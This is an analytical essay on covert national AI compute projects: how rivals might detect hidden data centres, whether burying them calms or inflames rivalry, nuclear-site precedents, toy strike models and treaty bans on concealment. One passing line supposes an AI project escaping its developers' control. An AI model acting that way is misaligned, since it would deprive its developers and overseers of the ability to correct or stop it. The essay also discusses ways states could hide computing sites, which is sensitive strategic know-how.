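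The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a more detailed estimate. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both sides do their jobs well. Under these assumptions, the group is 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% figure therefore seems to reflect the pessimistic end of the group's range.

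For 20.2 million chips, the range would be about 20,000 to 280,000, far below Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million. This is partly because Plan A's investigators can demand records from Nvidia and TSMC, while Koopmanschap and Barten use public data. Two rivals without an agreement would rely on spies instead, and their estimates would probably be better than those based on public data but worse than those of Plan A's investigators.

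The share is also less reassuring than it sounds because the scenario's world has many more chips. A commenter gives the median size of a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one of the scenario's authors replies that the figure doesn't account for detection. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

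### Purchases, people and messages

Four other searches depend less on the size of the building. The minimum sizes in the table are rough judgements.

| Search | What it can reveal | Smallest project it might find | Access needed | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and procurement records | Orders for chips, transformers and pumps | A few hundred chips | Public tenders, customs files, suppliers' help | Factories and other data centres buy the same parts |
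| Tracking researchers | Specialists who change jobs or stop publishing | A few dozen specialists | Papers, patents, job advertisements | Company secrecy, ordinary career moves |
| Informants | The project's purpose and progress | Any size | Contact with insiders and a safe way out for them | Sources can lie, exaggerate or misunderstand |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, orders and careless remarks | Any size, if staff use outside networks | Hacked phones, computers or cables | Much other government work is secret |

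Some military procurement records are public. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents that China's armed forces published over three years, and reports that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. But a government is unlikely to publish tenders for its most secret project, so such records are better evidence of ordinary military buying than of hidden projects.

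A front company can hide the buyer, but someone still has to make and ship the goods. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya's secret nuclear programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the suppliers of a data centre's other specialised components as well as the chipmakers. Asking these other suppliers would help detect an owner who had bought the chips years earlier and was only now building a data centre for them.

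CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* uses public sources to identify who in China is working towards general AI, and proposes a "watchboard" of indicators and keywords to monitor them. If 200 well-known specialists joined a hidden project and stopped publishing, they would leave the same gaps in the scientific literature whether the project had 10,000 chips or 100,000. The project could avoid most of those gaps by hiring people straight from university or letting its staff keep publishing on harmless subjects.

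Informants can explain what a building is for. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important by making technical spying cheap and filling its results with noise and disinformation. But the article also points out that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where spies will operate.

The number of insiders matters a great deal. If each of n people has a chance q of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

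1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of a project's 500 people has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the project has a 39% chance of being exposed that year. A closed state can probably make each person's chance much lower. The Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat had roughly 30,000 staff and went about 15 years without a decisive defection, which suggests a rate of something like one per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have only a 0.1% chance of exposure each year.

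MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would raise the chance of finding a hidden project by protecting whistleblowers and giving them asylum. Without a treaty, China could hide a project more easily than Western countries could. Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, partly because Beijing is freer to watch its own people. Many Chinese companies publish their models, but a secret project would not.

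Intercepting traffic reveals little about training, because the chips exchange their updates inside the building and the owner can disconnect the cluster from the outside world. A better target is the staff, who still use phones and communicate with their families and suppliers.

### Combining the methods

Suppose that four methods each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden project in a year, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

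1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 76%

and over two years it is 94%. These rates are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check on AI research, including a group aimed at covert projects, ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

Real methods also share blind spots. An underground site with its own generators could evade both satellites and grid analysts. If half of all hidden projects escaped all four methods, and each method had a 60% chance of finding any other project, each method's average chance would still be 30%. But the combined chance of finding a project would fall to 49% in the first year, and a second year of searching would raise it by only about one percentage point.

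A searcher gains most from combining methods that fail for different reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend checking satellite images against electricity records, since a building that looks normal may still use far more power than its appearance suggests. If a site evades both, recruiting someone who works there would help the searcher more than adding another kind of imaging.

More methods also produce more false alarms. If each method has a 5% chance a year of pointing to a project in a country that has none, four independent methods have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If a searcher starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden project, an alarm from any of the four would be right only about half the time. Waiting until two methods agree would raise that to 86%, but would lower the chance of finding a real project within a year from 76% to 35%. The frightened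 government that Arnold describes would probably not wait for a second alarm.

Some suspicions of hidden AI projects are almost impossible to dispel. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that a huge military complex near the Chinese capital might conceal an AI data centre. He reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to hide it. The same reasoning could cast suspicion on almost any large military excavation.

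### How searchers found secret nuclear sites

Governments have been hunting for hidden nuclear plants for decades, and their record is mixed.

| Site | Work began | Searchers learned its purpose | What gave it away | State of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | By August 2002, when exiles exposed it | Exiles' sources, then satellite images | More than four years from large-scale enrichment |
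| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | Early 2009 | Years of surveillance, then signs of equipment going in | No centrifuges yet |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | 2001 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside | A reactor close to completion |
| Enrichment hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to an American scientist | Running, according to North Korea |

Overhead images can reveal a building without revealing its purpose. American analysts had noticed Syria's reactor building by 2006 but could not tell what it was, because Syria had added false walls and a roof to hide the reactor's shape. Israel then obtained photographs of the interior, reportedly by copying them from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the building in September 2007.

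American intelligence agencies watched the tunnels at Fordow for several years before they were confident enough to call the site an enrichment plant. President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed the site publicly in September 2009, days after Iran had admitted to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building another plant. IAEA inspectors were not the first to discover Natanz, Fordow or al-Kibar. MIRI's draft treaty cites the help that states' intelligence has given the IAEA in Iran and North Korea as a reason to let each side's spies contribute to enforcement.

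Searchers also missed a great deal. By the time exiles exposed Natanz, Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret for about 17 years. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than 20. North Korea put its enrichment hall inside an existing building at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear complexes in the world. The North Korean case is the most worrying precedent for AI, because an owner could put a cluster in an old factory that already has a large power supply. These examples also exclude any site that nobody has found.

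False alarms also had serious consequences. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations and a large American donation of food, a team visited in 1999 and found an unfinished, mostly empty tunnel complex. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly on the mistaken claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

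A large AI project would be easier to find in some ways than a uranium enrichment site such as Fordow. Fordow needed a few megawatts of power, while 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 100. One company also makes most of the best chips. But enrichment leaves tiny uranium particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later. If the owner of an AI project removes the chips and destroys the drives, inspectors may find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply.

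### Knowing what a site is for, in time to act

A searcher who finds an AI data centre still has to learn who is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska, which Google isn't hiding, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment. It lists Google DeepMind as a user of the site, but marks this as "speculative".

The number of chips at a site limits how much training it can do in a given time, but Arnold's example of DeepSeek shows that this number does not determine how good the resulting model will be. An analyst who had located all of DeepSeek's chips could still have misjudged how capable its R1 model would be.

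The rival also has to identify the project and decide what to do before the owner finishes training the model. Suppose the rival needs 12 months after work on the site begins to notice it, six more to establish its purpose and two to decide what to do, or 20 in all. If the owner takes 18 months to build the site and five to train the model, the rival has three months left to act before training ends. If the owner instead converts an existing factory in eight months, training ends seven months before the rival decides, and by then the owner has probably copied the weights elsewhere.

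The nuclear searches were slower than this. About six years passed between the start of work at al-Kibar and the photographs that revealed its purpose, and Israel still had time to act only because the reactor was not yet running. An AI project that stayed hidden for that long could have trained several generations of models.

### Which sizes matter

Today a single hidden site would probably need around 100,000 H100-equivalents to alarm a rival by what it could train. That is enough to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months, whereas a site with 10,000 would need four years. But if better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, the number of chips needed to reach it in the same time after t months is

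N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/8)

The requirement would fall from 100,000 to 10,000 in about 27 months and to 1,000 in about 53.

Better chips also let an owner fit more compute into a site too small for satellites to find. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's Omaha site uses about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent now and should use about 0.44 by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site with the same mix of chips could therefore hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about 23,000 then. If both trends continue for two years, such a site could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in under three months.

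A racing rival might not worry much about that, because Grok 4 would be three years old by then. Frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a secret project would need a much larger site, or many smaller ones working together, to compete. But under a treaty that stopped frontier training, the same site could put its owner ahead of everyone who complied.

*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But it warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals can no longer make an agreement that doesn't depend on trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

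A finished model can already run on few enough chips to hide. On the earlier estimate, 5,000 H100s could run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. The chips would draw about 5 MW, which is in the range that Clymer's test did not cover.

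## Does protection calm a rivalry or inflame it?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines, and most strategists came to think this made both safer. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Two countries with unprotected missiles have the same problem, since whoever fires first can destroy the other's weapons. If both sides' missiles would survive an attack, neither gains by firing first.

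By Schelling's reasoning, it is better to protect weapons than people. A missile silo preserves its owner's ability to retaliate without reducing the rival's. A perfect shield over cities is more alarming, because its owner could start a war and expect to survive.

### What a bunker for an AI project protects

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking first makes sense only if the gain from success is greater than

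V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the enemy's missiles are exposed and π is 0.9, V* is about 122. If silos lower π to 0.1, V* rises to 9,100, so hardly any prize would justify the attack.

The paper argues that a country can safely wait in a nuclear standoff but not in an AGI race, because the winner of the race would dominate in every field and the loser could not retaliate. If so, a bunker for an AI project protects an attempt to make retaliation impossible.

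But AGI might not undermine nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks it very unlikely that AGI could give any country high confidence in a strike meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the AGI race keeps its deterrent and has less to fear from a rival's protected AI project. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

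Some AI systems resemble missiles in silos. If armed forces came to rely on finished models for cyber defence or early warning, a rival starting a war would be tempted to destroy those models first, and protecting them would remove that temptation. An owner could harden the few sites that run them and leave the training clusters exposed. A rival would still have some reason to worry, because the same chips could instead run AI systems that do AI research.

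In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a state's efforts to make itself safer often make other states less safe. He thought this danger was smallest when defence was easier than attack and when states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Burying a data centre makes it easier to defend, but rivals can't tell from the bunker whether its owner fears bombs or wants to dominate the world.

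The September 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, which raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres, could start this kind of spiral. A Chinese official who reads it has a good defensive reason to bury those data centres. An American analyst who sees the digging may take it as proof that China is preparing a bid for dominance. Mueller also notes that AI sites could come under attack in a war over Taiwan, so either country might harden them without any thought of winning an AI race.

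### The comparison with missile defence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare exposed AI projects to the cities that the superpowers agreed to leave undefended in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. American officials had come to fear that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. The Soviet Union would then worry that America was planning such a strike, and would build more missiles to ensure that some got through. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first rejected this reasoning, saying in 1967 that a system designed to save lives could not cause an arms race.

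The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to each defend two small areas, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. In 1974 the limit was reduced to one area each. Defending silos was acceptable because it preserved a country's ability to retaliate. The treaty banned nationwide defenses because they would have undermined the other country's ability to retaliate.

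A bunker protecting a project to build superintelligence is more like the nationwide shield, because both could free their owner from the fear of retaliation. But the comparison has a serious weakness. The missiles aimed at undefended cities were useful as a threat, though carrying it out would have been suicidal. An attack on an exposed data centre might be much less dangerous for the attacker, so a frightened government might launch one. Keeping projects exposed therefore leaves rivals a usable option to attack first, which is one of Mazarr's objections to MAIM.

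Missile defence also provoked rivals without leading them to attack the sites, even during construction. The Soviet Union built a defence around Moscow, and the United States briefly ran one in North Dakota. The United States began to put several warheads on each missile, partly to get past Soviet defences. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which President Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American defences. Fearon expects a near-perfect shield to have a similar effect, and suggests that rivals might smuggle in small nuclear devices or release underwater drones near ports.

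Adding warheads was a cheap way to counter missile defence, but whether a rival can counter a buried AI project cheaply depends on its resources. China could build a protected project of its own, although it has far fewer chips. Russia has little hope of keeping up, so it would have to rely on stolen models, nuclear threats or sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states can improve their ability to watch and sabotage each other's projects, so a rival might respond to a new bunker by investing in both. That would restore some of the old balance, but it would also make every other AI project easier to attack.

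### Why a rival might strike during construction

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes the usual explanation for preventive war, a commitment problem. The rising and declining states would both rather avoid war by agreeing that the rising state won't exploit its future power. But nothing would hold the rising state to that agreement once it was dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can.

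Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, whereas many theories treat such shifts as something that just happens, as when one economy grows faster than another. If a rival can see the decision to invest, its threat of war deters the investment and peace holds. If it can't, the investor is tempted to finish in secret and then reveal the result. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely a state is to launch one against an innocent country. Protection could therefore prevent some mistaken wars by making attacks less effective.

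It can also give a rival a reason to hurry, as a simple model shows. The numbers here are invented. A rival thinks that an AI project has a probability r of causing it a loss L. An attack costs C, including retaliation, and succeeds with chance s₀ now or s₁ after the owner has hardened the site. If the rival strikes now, it pays C for certain and still suffers the loss if the project was dangerous and the attack failed:

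C + r × L × (1 − s₀)

If it waits, it learns whether the project is dangerous and attacks only if it is:

r × (C + L × (1 − s₁))

Striking now is better when

r × L × (s₀ − s₁) > (1 − r) × C

The left side is the value of attacking while the site is easier to destroy. The right side is the expected cost of an attack that proves unnecessary. Let L be 100, C 20, r 0.3 and s₀ 0.8.

| Chance of success after hardening (s₁) | Expected cost of striking now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
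|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no hardening) | 26 | 12 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 26 | 21 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 26 | 27 | Strike now |
| 0.1 | 26 | 30 | Strike now |

In the last row, the rival would not attack later even if it knew the project was dangerous, because a 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 100 is worth only 10, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking. Its choice is therefore between attacking now and never attacking.

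Once the bunker is finished, the rival has no reason to hurry, because waiting no longer lowers its chance of success. If s₁ is 0.3, attacking the finished site immediately has an expected loss of 41, compared with 27 for waiting. The dangerous period is during construction, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to consider sabotage then. They think that even rumours of hardening could make rivals more fearful.

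In the model, an owner can also lower the risk by starting to dig while rivals still think a dangerous breakthrough is unlikely. With s₁ at 0.3, the rival strikes now only if r is above about 0.29. Credible threats of retaliation also help. If they raise C from 20 to 22, waiting again becomes the rival's better choice.

But digging may change r. Suppose that an owner seeking dominance is twice as likely to dig as one with innocent aims. A rival that started with r at 0.3 should then raise it to 0.46. With s₁ at 0.5, the rival strikes immediately if r exceeds 0.4, so hardening that looked tolerable in the table becomes a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja draw a similar inference from hardening combined with a refusal of inspections.

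### Iran's buried plants

Iran put its enrichment halls at Natanz under several metres of earth and concrete, then built a second plant inside the mountain at Fordow. Around the start of 2012, when Fordow began enriching uranium, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity". He argued that once Fordow held enough centrifuges, an Israeli attack could no longer stop the programme, even if Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb. In the model, this is the closing gap between s₀ and s₁.

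Israel prepared to attack several times but held back. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that the chief of staff had not considered the armed forces ready in 2010, and that two senior ministers had refused to support an attack in 2011. A possible date in 2012 clashed with a joint exercise with the United States. Israel was unsure an attack would succeed and feared the consequences of acting against American wishes. It also had a powerful ally that could wait longer before striking, because the United States was acquiring a bomb that could reach deeper than any of Israel's.

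Diplomacy then reduced the danger for a time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and put most of its centrifuges into storage. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed work at Fordow the next year. In 2020, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. Iran blamed sabotage and started digging a new site in a nearby mountain.

Israel finally attacked in June 2025, and American bombers hit Fordow nine days later. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which had raised Israel's estimate of the danger. Israeli raids in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, and Iran's ally Hezbollah had lost much of its strength, so an attack was more likely to succeed and would bring Israel fewer losses. The United States had also had years to plan how to bomb Fordow, which is built inside a mountain.

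The history of Fordow fits part of the model, since pressure to attack was high just before the plant came into use. But the attack came more than 13 years after the plant opened, because the odds of success and what an attacker stood to lose had changed again. Once a bunker is finished, rivals have time to design a weapon for it, but an AI project would probably need less than 13 years of protection.

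The attack did not settle the dispute, since Iran and the United States were at war again by March 2026. The model assumes that one successful attack ends the danger, but an attack on an AI project would probably only delay the project. The rival might have to attack repeatedly and incur C each time, which makes striking early less attractive.

### Silos that nobody attacked

The Soviet Union protected its missiles without provoking an attack. In 1961, when it had only a few long-range missiles and most of its bombers were exposed, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen helped plan a surprise attack on these forces for use in the Berlin crisis. The planning study found that it might work, but that a few surviving Soviet weapons could still kill millions of Americans. President Kennedy did not order it. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that a secure Soviet force would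 make the balance more stable. The United States watched by satellite as the Soviet Union dug silos for the rest of the decade, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles, most of them hardened.

In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite pictures found about 300 new missile silos in three Chinese deserts. China finished the silos without being attacked. They alarmed American officials, and in 2023 a commission set up by Congress urged the United States to prepare to deploy more warheads.

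These cases support Mazarr's view because the window for attack was plainly closing and the stronger country let it close. But a silo is only a partial guide to an AI bunker, because it secured the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate without giving it a prospect of victory. The more useful lesson concerns C. Even a weak nuclear force made a surprise attack too dangerous for Kennedy, and the United States and China both have far stronger forces now. Israel did not face that danger in 2025, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

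RAND researchers quoted in the newsletter Import AI write that preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival, and thinks using force to prevent this would be worth the losses. Burdette and Demelash think a war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one.

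If they are right, construction is riskiest when one country already has AGI and the other starts to bury a project that could catch up. The leader would then have the most to lose by waiting, and perhaps better weapons to attack with. Most of the debate concerns Chinese fears about American bunkers, but if the United States got AGI first, a Chinese bunker might be the more dangerous one to build.

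### Imitation and heavier weapons

Rivals are more likely to copy a project's protection than to bomb the project. If the United States buried its main training sites, China would have a strong reason to do the same. Each country would then lose much of its power to stop the other's projects, even one that was about to escape its developers' control.

China and the United States would probably not finish protecting their projects at the same time. China's largest known sites are small enough to fit in an existing mine, whereas a leading American one would need new excavation. China might therefore protect a project first, though a less powerful one, and could then attack American projects without fearing a similar attack in return. The United States might anticipate this and strike the mine while China was converting it.

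Protection can also push a rival towards heavier weapons. Suppose the rival already knows the project is dangerous, with L still at 100. Sabotage has a downside of 20 for the rival and succeeds 80% of the time. A missile attack has a downside of 60 and succeeds 90% of the time. Sabotage is worth 60 on balance (80 − 20) and missiles 30 (90 − 60), so the rival chooses sabotage. If hardening cuts the success rate of sabotage to 30% and does not affect the missiles, sabotage is worth only 10 (30 − 20) and the rival chooses missiles.

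A reliable heavy weapon can also make a rival more patient. In the earlier example with s₁ at 0.3, the expected loss was 27 from waiting and 26 from striking immediately. If the rival could use the heavy attack later, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 21, and the rival would have no reason to rush. America's larger bomb may have had this effect on Israel in 2012. The heavy weapon lowers the chance of an early, mistaken attack but makes any later attack more destructive.

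A rival could also apply pressure without targeting AI facilities, such as through the sanctions and proxy wars that Delaney mentions. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect that a state unable to disable a project might threaten other assets. A state that buries its AI cluster still has exposed ports, oil terminals and overseas bases. A rival that attacked those instead would start a much wider conflict and might still fail to stop the AI project.

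### Pace and secrecy

Hardening is most provocative at a moderate pace. An owner can copy model weights to another site in hours, which leaves a rival almost no time to organise an attack first. Burying a project takes years, but this can also be safe if the rival learns whether the project is dangerous before the work has made much progress. Suppose that hardening will take three years and lower an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, but that the rival will know within one year whether the project is dangerous. After that year, the chance will still be about 0.63. The gain from striking now rather than waiting is 5, well below the expected loss of 14 from an unnecessary attack, so the rival waits. If the owner could finish hardening within that year, the gain would be 15 and the rival would strike.

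Slow hardening has a drawback for an owner whose project turns out to be dangerous, because the rival can still attack a half-finished bunker. It suits an owner with nothing to hide, who can also help the rival learn about the project faster by letting it visit.

Secret hardening avoids provoking the rival until it is discovered, but it gives up any deterrent effect. Brendan Green and Austin Long studied this choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), using American military capabilities from the Cold War. They argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if the adversary could not easily counter it and if the state has others that could do a similar job. By that reasoning, the owner of an AI project should reveal that it has many backup copies, because a rival can do little with the information, but should hide the route of a bunker's cooling water, because a rival who knew it could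 cut off the cooling with one well-aimed bomb.

A rival that suspects secret hardening may attack an owner that isn't doing any. Suppose hardening would lower a later attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3. With r at 0.3, the rival strikes now only if it puts the chance of secret hardening above 93%. With r at 0.5, it strikes if it puts that chance above 40%. A government that already fears a breakthrough may attack on fairly weak evidence of hardening, as Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts.

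Hiding an AI project may lead a rival to attack the wrong place. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that mistakenly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide such work. The state fires missiles at the site, risking nuclear war, while the real project continues elsewhere.

### Evidence that would favour each view

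The best evidence would come from inside governments. If Chinese planning papers were mostly about the danger of an American attack on Chinese data centres, Mazarr would have good reason to expect protection on both sides to calm the rivalry. If they were mostly about what the United States would do with superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction of panic would be more plausible. Mueller suggests that China may instead be content to follow quickly and put AGI to better use once the Americans have built it. In that case it might not care much about American bunkers, but would care a great deal about losing access to American research.

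If a rival treated the completion of a data centre as a deadline, as Barak did in his warning about a particular plant, that would suggest construction was creating pressure to attack. So would sabotage of tunnelling machines, or orders for bombs that could reach a particular depth. If the rival instead saw the digging, started its own and left its attack plans alone, that would support the view that protection calms a rivalry. Russia and the Emirates may soon provide examples, but both are planning bunkers to protect against enemies that have already bombed data centres, so an attack on a half-built site would be weak evidence of how a country at peace would behave.

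War games could test the question more directly. Half the teams could face a rival that starts to bury its main cluster, and the other half an otherwise identical rival that does not. Organisers could then compare how often and how soon each group attacks. They could also vary whether the rival allows visits and how long the digging takes. Players don't face real bombs, so the number of attacks would be a poor forecast of real behaviour, but a large difference between the groups would be useful evidence about the bunker's effect.

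## Agreements that forbid concealment

Rivals can also agree to ban concealment. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1972, when each was counting the other's missiles by satellite, and they repeated the ban in most of their later arms treaties. A similar agreement on AI would ban secret data centres and give each side earlier warning of new ones, but it would also make it easier for each side to find targets to attack.

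### What the treaties forbid

Article XII of the ABM Treaty lets each side check the other's compliance with national technical means and forbids interference with them. It also bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", but exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, has the same rule in its Article V, which the National Academies have reprinted.

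A measure breaks this rule only if it is deliberate and makes compliance harder to check. The Soviet Union could keep building submarines in covered halls because it was already doing so. If it had put a new roof over an open-air missile depot, the United States could have complained.

The two countries kept the rule in Article XV of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), which they signed in 1979, and added understandings about two disputed practices. During a flight test, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers. The other side can intercept the telemetry and use it to estimate the missile's size and how many warheads it carries. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where this impeded verification. It also banned shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification.

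### How the rule worked in practice

From 1973 the US Air Force put prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres over some Minuteman silos while it reinforced the silos. The United States said the shelters kept the weather off, but the Soviet Union complained that they hid the work. The two sides discussed this privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled compliance and ambiguous situations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, and the SALT II understanding followed two years later.

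The commission also had to settle what an underground structure was for, and a buried data centre would raise a similar question. In 1973 American satellites detected the Soviet Union digging what looked like new missile silos, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. Soviet officials said they were underground launch-control posts. The United States eventually accepted this explanation but did not close the matter until 1977. Four years is long enough for an AI developer to build a data centre and train several models.

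The dispute over telemetry went worse. The Soviet Union encrypted more and more of its test data, and the Reagan administration declared this a violation. Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans were missing. The Americans would not say, because that would have revealed what their listening stations could pick up. SALT II never entered into force, and in 1986 the United States stopped observing its limits.

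Vague wording had made such disputes likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that key terms were left undefined because this suited Soviet plans for new weapons. Heritage was hostile to the treaties, but the telemetry dispute supports part of its criticism. A ban on encryption that "impedes verification" is hard to enforce if neither side will say what it needs to verify.

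### Displays, inspections and early declarations

Later treaties relied less on judging a state's motives and more on specific duties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had six hours after an American request to open the garage roofs at a mobile-missile base and bring the missiles into the open. START I, signed in 1991, let each side request up to seven displays a year. It also banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over recordings of its test flights. The two sides notified each other when they moved weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

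The IAEA requires states to declare new nuclear sites in advance, but a state that fears an attack has the most reason to declare late. States originally had to send the agency a plant's design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme, the agency began requiring states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but went back to the old one in 2007, which the IAEA said Iran could not do on its own. Iran did not declare its enrichment plant at Fordow until September 2009. It explained that its plant at Natanz was under threat of attack and that it wanted a second one so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed the first.

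Requiring large AI data centres to be declared at the time of the decision to build would give a rival up to two years' warning, compared with six months if the deadline were 180 days before the chips arrive.

MIRI's draft treaty would give much less. The latest published version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Article V would give each state 120 days to register its clusters, including their locations and their chips' serial numbers, and would require updates at least every 90 days. Because the register covers chips but not buildings, a state could finish an empty hall under a mountain before it had anything to register, and then give 14 days' notice that it was moving chips in. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the move,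 which is some protection, but only after the hall was built.

### Roofs, encryption and trade secrets

A ban on concealment would be harder to apply to data centres than to missile silos, because companies routinely conceal things for ordinary reasons. The table shows how a treaty might separate permitted concealment from forbidden concealment.

| Practice | Ordinary reason | What would make it concealment |
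|---|---|---|
| Roofs | Weather | A new cover over cooling equipment that satellites could see before |
| Encryption | Theft of weights and data | Refusal to supply agreed figures, such as power use, in readable form |
| Trade secrets | Competition | Withholding chip counts or addresses that the treaty requires |
| Batteries that smooth power use | Strain on the grid | False meter readings |
| Nets and camouflage | Drones | Hiding an undeclared site, or refusing to remove them for an agreed display |
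| Burial | Bombs | Undeclared halls, disguised entrances or hidden cooling pipes |

What counts as concealment depends on what the treaty limits. Encrypted traffic could completely hide a violation of a limit on what chips may compute, but it hides nothing relevant to a limit on the number of chips at a site. The experience with telemetry suggests that negotiators should list the readings each side has to share and allow encryption of everything else.

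The ABM Treaty's ban on concealment exempted current construction practices. An AI treaty with the same exemption would need a cutoff date earlier than its signing, or data centre owners would have a reason to adopt camouflage beforehand. Russia's digital ministry already recommends making data centres harder to see from the air. MIRI's draft copies the ban but leaves out the exemption. That removes the loophole, but states could then argue over whether an ordinary roof counts as concealment.

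Another problem is that MIRI's draft counts "cyber" capabilities among national technical means. States could use these capabilities only in line with international law, but they disagree about what the law allows in cyberspace. If one state hacks another's data centre to check compliance, an engineer who closes the security hole might be interfering with verification. If the treaty forbade closing such holes, no developer could meet RAND's higher security levels. A treaty could avoid this by forbidding interference with satellites and agreed sensors but not with hacking.

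### Whether a treaty should ban burial

A ban on concealment would not by itself ban building underground. Missile silos are underground, and both superpowers remained free to reinforce them, because each side could still count the lids by satellite. A buried data centre would not be hidden if its owner declared it, left its entrances visible and let inspectors read its power meters.

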